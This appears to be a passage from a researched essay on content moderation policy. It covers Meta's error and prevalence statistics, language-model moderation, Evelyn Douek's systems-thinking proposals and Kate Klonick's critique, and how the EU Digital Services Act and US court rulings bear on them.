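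Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described the problem in Douek's terms. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. It turned off its most error-prone systems, raised the thresholds on others and sometimes required several layers of review before removal. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%.

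The company then began publishing a worldwide figure for precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. That still meant more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, according to company figures reported by Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. The combined total is more than half a million a day. These figures are not comparable with the 105 million actions of 2020, because Meta's explanation of the count, *False Positive Volume* (2025), includes spam.

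Precision then held steady on Facebook and rose on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025, but by mid-2026 precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that land on rule-breaking material. It reported little change for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception on Facebook was violent and graphic content:

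| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Starting point | Meta, May 2025 |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes | Meta, May 2025 |
| Spring 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes | Meta, August 2025 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples | Meta, December 2025; figure from Meta, March 2026 |
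| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software | Meta, March 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world | Meta, 2026 |

The company's explanation for spring 2025 is the best evidence here for Douek's argument, because it attributes an increase in harmful content to the effort to remove fewer permitted posts. The trade-off isn't fixed, though. In late 2025, Facebook users saw less violent content after engineers adjusted the detection software, while the rate of mistakes stayed about the same apart from the bug. The apparent tripling since 2024 is much weaker evidence, because the change in labelling makes the earlier and later numbers hard to compare.

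The trade publication Social Media Today responded to the reported drop in mistakes by pointing out that a company that enforces less will automatically make fewer wrongful removals, while letting more harm through. Precision partly answers this objection because it is a rate, so it doesn't improve merely because the number of removals falls. But Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines it as the accuracy of the actions the company took, so it doesn't measure the violations the company missed.

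Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that users produced. In the invented example, the loose threshold would also wrongly remove less than 0.1% of all content, even though most of its removals would be wrong.

Besides changing its thresholds, Meta dropped restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, as Nightingale reports. Meta counts mistakes against its current rules, so a post that it used to forbid and now allows no longer counts as a missed violation. This may help explain why outside counts look worse. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's report for the first half of 2026 lists no comparable increase. Both could be accurate, since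 a comment can be hateful by the group's standards and permitted by Meta's.

Meta has done part of what Douek asked by saying which mistake it wanted to make less often and publishing a rate for that mistake. It has not said how much additional harm it would accept in return. Outsiders cannot work this out from the figures, because precision is a share of removed items and prevalence is a share of views.

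### What language models change

Meta has meanwhile been giving more of this work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to Meta, the models were outperforming human reviewers in some policy areas by May 2025, and later that year they did better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common scam tactic.

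Better models can reduce both kinds of error at once. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the share of Facebook views that were of prohibited nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, and the overall precision of its enforcement did not fall.

In the invented example, a better model might catch 900,000 violations while wrongly removing only 99,900 posts. That would halve the mistakes made under the strict threshold. The company could then lower the threshold again to catch another 50,000 violations, perhaps while wrongly removing 300,000 more posts, or six for each additional violation caught. Far fewer people would suffer from mistakes, but the company would still have to decide whether six wrongful removals were too many to accept for catching one more violation.

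Some choices about which mistakes to make also become harder to see. Meta uses language models to remove posts from the human review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This gives reviewers more time for difficult cases, but when a model is wrong, a harmful post stays up and no reviewer looks at it. In March 2026, Meta said it was also starting to use AI to measure how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms. If the models that enforce the rules and the models that measure the results miss the same kinds of posts, the published figures will leave out those posts too.

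## From the article to systems thinking: what regulators should do

In "Governing Online Speech", Douek leaves most decisions about speech to the platforms. She limits governments to defining illegal content, making platforms weigh interests openly, and verifying that the platforms' systems work as the companies claim. Without regulation, companies choose which moderation figures to publish and check those figures themselves. Douek wants regulators to check them instead.

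Douek warns regulators not to punish platforms for individual mistakes, because a platform gains almost nothing from any one post. Suppose a post earns a company one cent in advertising, and the fine for leaving up an illegal post is $10,000. The company then saves money by deleting any post with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being illegal. Real companies also want to avoid annoying their users, which would raise that threshold somewhat. But the fine would still push them to delete many legal posts, even if the legislature meant to ban only illegal ones.

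Individual mistakes are also weak evidence of a bad system. Douek quotes the scholars Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker, who point out that social media has so much material that anyone can find a little evidence of anything. Critics rely on such examples because companies don't release the data that would show how common a failure is. Voluntary disclosure won't fix this, because a company that publishes more than its rivals attracts more criticism. Douek therefore wants the law to require transparency from every large platform, with lighter duties for small ones so that compliance costs don't keep new competitors out.

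Douek takes her model for checking what companies disclose from banking, by way of a report commissioned by the French government. Auditors verify that a bank has proper systems for preventing unlawful transactions, and regulators don't punish the bank for each one that gets through. An auditor of a platform might ask whether removals rose because of better detection or more careless decisions. Facebook's civil rights audit found that simple changes to the screens moderators use could make their decisions more accurate. This kind of supervision also keeps the government out of decisions about what people may say.

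The comparison with bank audits is imperfect because bank auditors check a bank's systems against the law, whereas platform auditors would mostly check a company's systems against its own rules. A platform with very lax rules could therefore pass easily.

Finally, Douek advises against writing today's arrangements into law while companies are still experimenting. She thought transparency and "procedural rights to challenge decisions" were most likely to keep the system open to change. Within a year she had become much more sceptical of those rights.

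### Moderation as administration

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Harvard Law Review, 2022), Douek argues that most regulators and scholars picture moderation as a rough copy of the courts. In this picture, a policy team writes rules, moderators apply them post by post, and unhappy users appeal. Facebook encouraged the comparison by presenting its Oversight Board as a kind of supreme court. The article first circulated as a draft called "Content Moderation as Administration".

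Douek thinks moderation is closer to the work of a government agency that handles claims in bulk, and calls it "mass speech administration". Platforms make the most important decisions before any particular case arises, when they choose which posts the software will scan, how easily users can report abuse, and which outside organisations may label a post false. By the time a moderator sees a post, these choices have largely determined what will happen to it.

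Some removals make no sense if one looks only at the post. Much of the material that Russian operatives spread around the 2016 US election, such as a Bernie Sanders colouring book, was harmless in itself, as Douek told Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show*. Platforms objected to the way the accounts worked together and hid who was running them. A moderator who reviewed one of those posts on appeal would have found nothing wrong with it.

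Douek mainly disputes the belief that more appeals make platforms more accountable. She cites a figure from the Oversight Board, which received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post taken down. She sees no reason to think Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts, so a company that learned about its mistakes only from appeals would hear mostly from speakers rather than the people they harm. Some violations produce no complaints. Before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, for example, members of private groups who enjoyed the conversations there had little reason to report them.

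A successful appeal also doesn't fix the cause of the mistake. If software confuses a dialect with abuse, restoring one post won't stop it from making the same mistake with others. Douek doubts that human reviewers always improve accuracy, and she mocks a proposal to give users six months to appeal, by which time "the world's moved on". Her objection is fair for most posts, but much less so when someone has lost an account that her business depends on.

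### What she would require instead

The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow went through the draft's proposals in Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022). The main ones were:

| Proposal | What a platform or regulator would do | What it would reveal or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of functions | Keep staff who enforce the rules apart from those responsible for growth, advertising or lobbying | Prevent commercial or political interference in enforcement |
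| Disclosure of outside influence | Report contacts with fact-checkers, governments and other outside decision-makers | Reveal who is really behind a removal |
| Disclosure about systems | Keep and release data on where errors fall, and on the effects of labels, reduced distribution and design changes | Reveal weak spots, and whether milder measures work |
| Annual plans | Explain each year what the rules are for, how the company will enforce them and what could go wrong | Make companies anticipate problems and leave a record that others can check |
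| Quality assurance | Define and test the quality of decisions | Reveal whether impressive removal figures conceal poor decisions |
| Aggregated claims | Review all the adverse decisions under one rule over a set period | Reveal patterns that no single appeal would show |
| Outside complaints body | Investigate complaints and penalise companies that fail to disclose | Prevent companies from disclosing only what suits them |

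Douek proposes a separation of functions in response to reports that Facebook's lobbyists and growth teams had overruled its moderators. An appeal might correct one such decision afterwards, if the affected user filed one. Douek would rather prevent the interference by keeping these teams apart from moderators, as banks and government agencies do with staff who have conflicting incentives.

The White House's response to a tweet shows why contacts with governments matter. Lawfare's *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem* (2023), an essay by Twitter's former head of site integrity, recounts that the model Chrissy Teigen insulted President Trump in a crude tweet in September 2019, and that a former Twitter employee later told Congress the White House had asked the company to remove it. A report that only counted removed tweets would not have disclosed the request.

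The annual plans would also let companies learn from one another. After Twitter introduced its prompt to read an article before sharing it, 40% more users opened the article first, according to figures Douek gave Hendrix. She does not want the law to make every platform copy the prompt, since it might not work elsewhere and something better may come along. She wants companies to publish what they tried and what happened, so that regulators know more before they write stricter rules. Her precedent for this gradual approach, Pluralistic reports, is American privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission first made companies publish privacy policies and abide by them, which built evidence and political support for regulation.

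Much of this develops the advice she gave in 2021. She still recommends audits, compulsory transparency and room for experiment, and she still insists on reasons, since the annual plans must explain what each rule is for. But she changed her mind about individual appeals. In 2021 she wanted reliable appeals to correct inevitable mistakes, whereas by 2022 she was calling the pursuit of ever more individual rights "accountability theatre".

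Her two positions address different needs. Reviewing 10,000 removals together is a better way to find a faulty classifier than hearing 10,000 separate appeals, but it doesn't help a user whose account the company wrongly closed unless someone also reopens the account. If a platform deliberately accepts some wrongful removals to catch more abuse, it owes something to the users whose content it wrongly removes. Her 2021 argument for appeals as a remedy therefore still holds, even though she later doubted that they are a good way to supervise a company.

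### Klonick's reply

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, wrote *The New Governors* (2018), a much-cited study of how platforms moderate speech. Douek uses its title when describing the "standard picture", her name for the court-like view of moderation that she rejects. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick replies that scholars never held that view.

She notes that Douek builds the standard picture from eight works cited in a footnote, without explaining why she chose them. Several of them contain the points that Douek finds missing. Douek quotes Rebecca MacKinnon's description of Facebook staff as lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but MacKinnon had just described a system that combined automated software with human review. Douek also cites the legal scholar Kyle Langvardt for the idea that platforms should offer users hearings, but Langvardt was describing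 that idea and went on to say that individual challenges would not "translate to anything systemic". Klonick herself had written in 2018 that automatic screening did the "vast majority" of moderation.

Klonick's objection weakens the article's claim to originality more than its case for reform. She is convincing about the scholarship. Langvardt is an especially strong example, because he had already made the argument that Douek presents as a correction to writers like him. But Klonick largely agrees with Douek's criticism of regulators. She accepts that appeals are often inadequate and come too late, and that reformers have relied on them too heavily. She blames journalists and lawmakers for this, and points out that Douek offers no evidence that academics misled them.

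Klonick also complains that Douek never properly defines "systems thinking". In the literature that uses the term, it means studying how the parts of a whole affect one another, including effects that no single part would produce. Individual decisions are among those parts. At Facebook, for example, human reviewers' decisions on reported posts fed back into the automatic filters. A theory that treats individual review as separate from the system is therefore incomplete.

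This is a good objection to Douek's terminology. She uses "systemic" mostly to mean "decided in advance and affecting many posts", which is a useful idea but not a theory of systems. The suggestion that she makes readers choose between individual review and system design is less fair. She states in a heading that review after the fact can be systemic, and her aggregated claims would use past decisions to find faults in the design.

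The two scholars disagree most about enforcement. Klonick reads the article as giving a government agency power over the "quality" of moderation, with more specific standards to come later, though Douek admits that people dispute what "quality" means. Klonick calls this "blank-check authority" over citizens' speech. Douek described a milder proposal to Hendrix, in which companies would assess the risks to enforcing their own rules, and the government could not tell them what error rate to meet or which kind of mistake to prefer. Even a modest power to demand information is dangerous, because an agency can use it against companies whose moderation it dislikes. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, whose privacy work Douek had held up as a precedent, opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship".

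Klonick adds that forced disclosure may produce more theatre. She cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that factory workers under closer observation became better at hiding what they were doing. Ari Waldman shares part of this worry, though he admired the draft when he reviewed it for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work. He compared the usual view of moderation to a Roman emperor deciding a gladiator's fate with his thumb. He thought Douek had changed the terms of the debate and liked the idea of protected staff whose only job is to argue for fair moderation. But he warned of "managerialism", in which compliance departments produce documents that satisfy a regulator and change little. Doctorow, also an admirer, thought Douek's diagnosis was stronger than her remedies.

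Independent access to data is the best protection against this. A company can write an impressive annual plan about hate speech in Burmese, but researchers with access to a sample of Burmese posts can test whether the plan works.

Douek's view of the Oversight Board changed in the same way as her view of appeals. Klonick recalls that in 2020 Douek welcomed the Board as a check on decisions that Facebook made in private. By 2022 she was criticising it for telling Facebook to give users more notice, more reasons and more human review. *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) cites a later article by Douek titled *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*.

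### Europe adopts both approaches

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. The Act combines the individual rights Douek distrusts with the system-level supervision she favours.

A platform that removes a post must generally tell the user why. The user then has six months to complain to the platform, which can't leave the decision entirely to software. The user can also go to an independent dispute body. Each year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. They must give approved researchers access to data and keep their compliance officers independent of the rest of the business.

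In *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, Keller (2022) criticised the Act's rules on individual moderation decisions while lawmakers were still negotiating it. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, broadly supported the Act but thought it would turn the methods of Facebook and YouTube into a legal standard. Those companies break moderation decisions into small, repeatable steps. The draft required platforms to give notice and reasons for each removal and to allow an appeal, and YouTube removes about four billion comments a year. Spammers and trolls could file groundless appeals to waste a platform's money. Keller suggested that reviewing random samples of removals might produce fairer results for the same effort.

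Smaller companies could cut these costs by moderating less, or go out of business. Either result would hurt users who want alternatives to the largest platforms, such as Reddit, with its volunteer moderators, or Mastodon, with its network of independently run servers. Keller contrasted the Act with the EU's data protection law, which drew on decades of experience with an earlier directive. Lawmakers had no comparable experience of regulating moderation.

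The final Act met some of Keller's concerns. It exempts small firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, from the appeals rules, and platforms need not explain the removal of deceptive bulk advertising. But a firm with 60 employees still has to run the full process. Keller's criticism also applies to Douek's proposals. Annual plans, quality standards and separate departments are features of large companies too, and a regulator that required them could lock in Facebook's way of working just as easily as one that required appeals.

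The Act mostly follows Douek's advice about single errors. A platform is not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post, and the large fines, up to 6% of worldwide turnover, are for breaches of the Act's own duties. But the incentive to over-remove returns once someone reports a post, because the platform then risks liability if it wrongly leaves the post up.

Early enforcement used both halves of the law. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals did not let users properly explain why they disagreed with a decision. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission could establish all three faults without deciding whether any post should have stayed up, which is the kind of regulation Douek recommends.

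Her main reservation is about the risk assessments, in which the Act makes the largest platforms consider dangers to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among other things. Douek told Hendrix that a similar American law would probably be unconstitutional, because the government would be judging how much harm lawful speech does. She would limit the assessment to the risk that a platform fails to enforce its own rules. That is safer for speech, but a regulator could then do nothing about a platform with dangerous rules, as long as it enforced them.

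### What American courts allow

US courts have since made even her narrower version harder to enact. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts, and required them to explain individual decisions. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in its own expression when it applies its standards to select and arrange posts in a feed, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't interfere with those choices to create a better balance of views.

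This protects platforms from governments that want to dictate their rules, which Douek never suggested they should do. It also threatens some of her proposals. A law ordering newspapers to keep their editors apart from their advertising staff would face an immediate First Amendment challenge, and a platform could now bring a similar challenge to a law requiring separation of functions.

Courts soon began to block disclosure requirements as well. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a California law that required companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. It held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because companies would have to give opinions on which speech is harmful. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that platforms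 tell California how they define hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforce their policies on them. California agreed in 2025 to stop enforcing those provisions.

Douek's annual plans would include much of the same information. A plan about how accurately a company enforces its rules might fare better than one about the harm speech causes, but a company can hardly describe how it enforces a hate speech rule without saying what it counts as hate speech.

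Courts have left more room for regulating recommendations. The majority in *Moody* said it was not deciding about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of a law restricting personalised feeds for children, reasoning that whether such a feed is expressive depends on how it works. By contrast, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it, as the company's own speech. It therefore held that Section 230 did not protect the company from her mother's lawsuit. Courts hearing such lawsuits supervise design by penalising its worst results, which could give platforms the same reason to over-remove content that Douek warned about in 2021.

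The *X Corp.* ruling left one opening for her approach. The judges suggested that a narrower law might require a company to disclose a sample of the posts it removed, without having to explain each decision. Outsiders could compare this sample with the company's published rules to estimate how often it removes permitted posts. To estimate how many violations it misses, they would also need a sample of the posts it left up.
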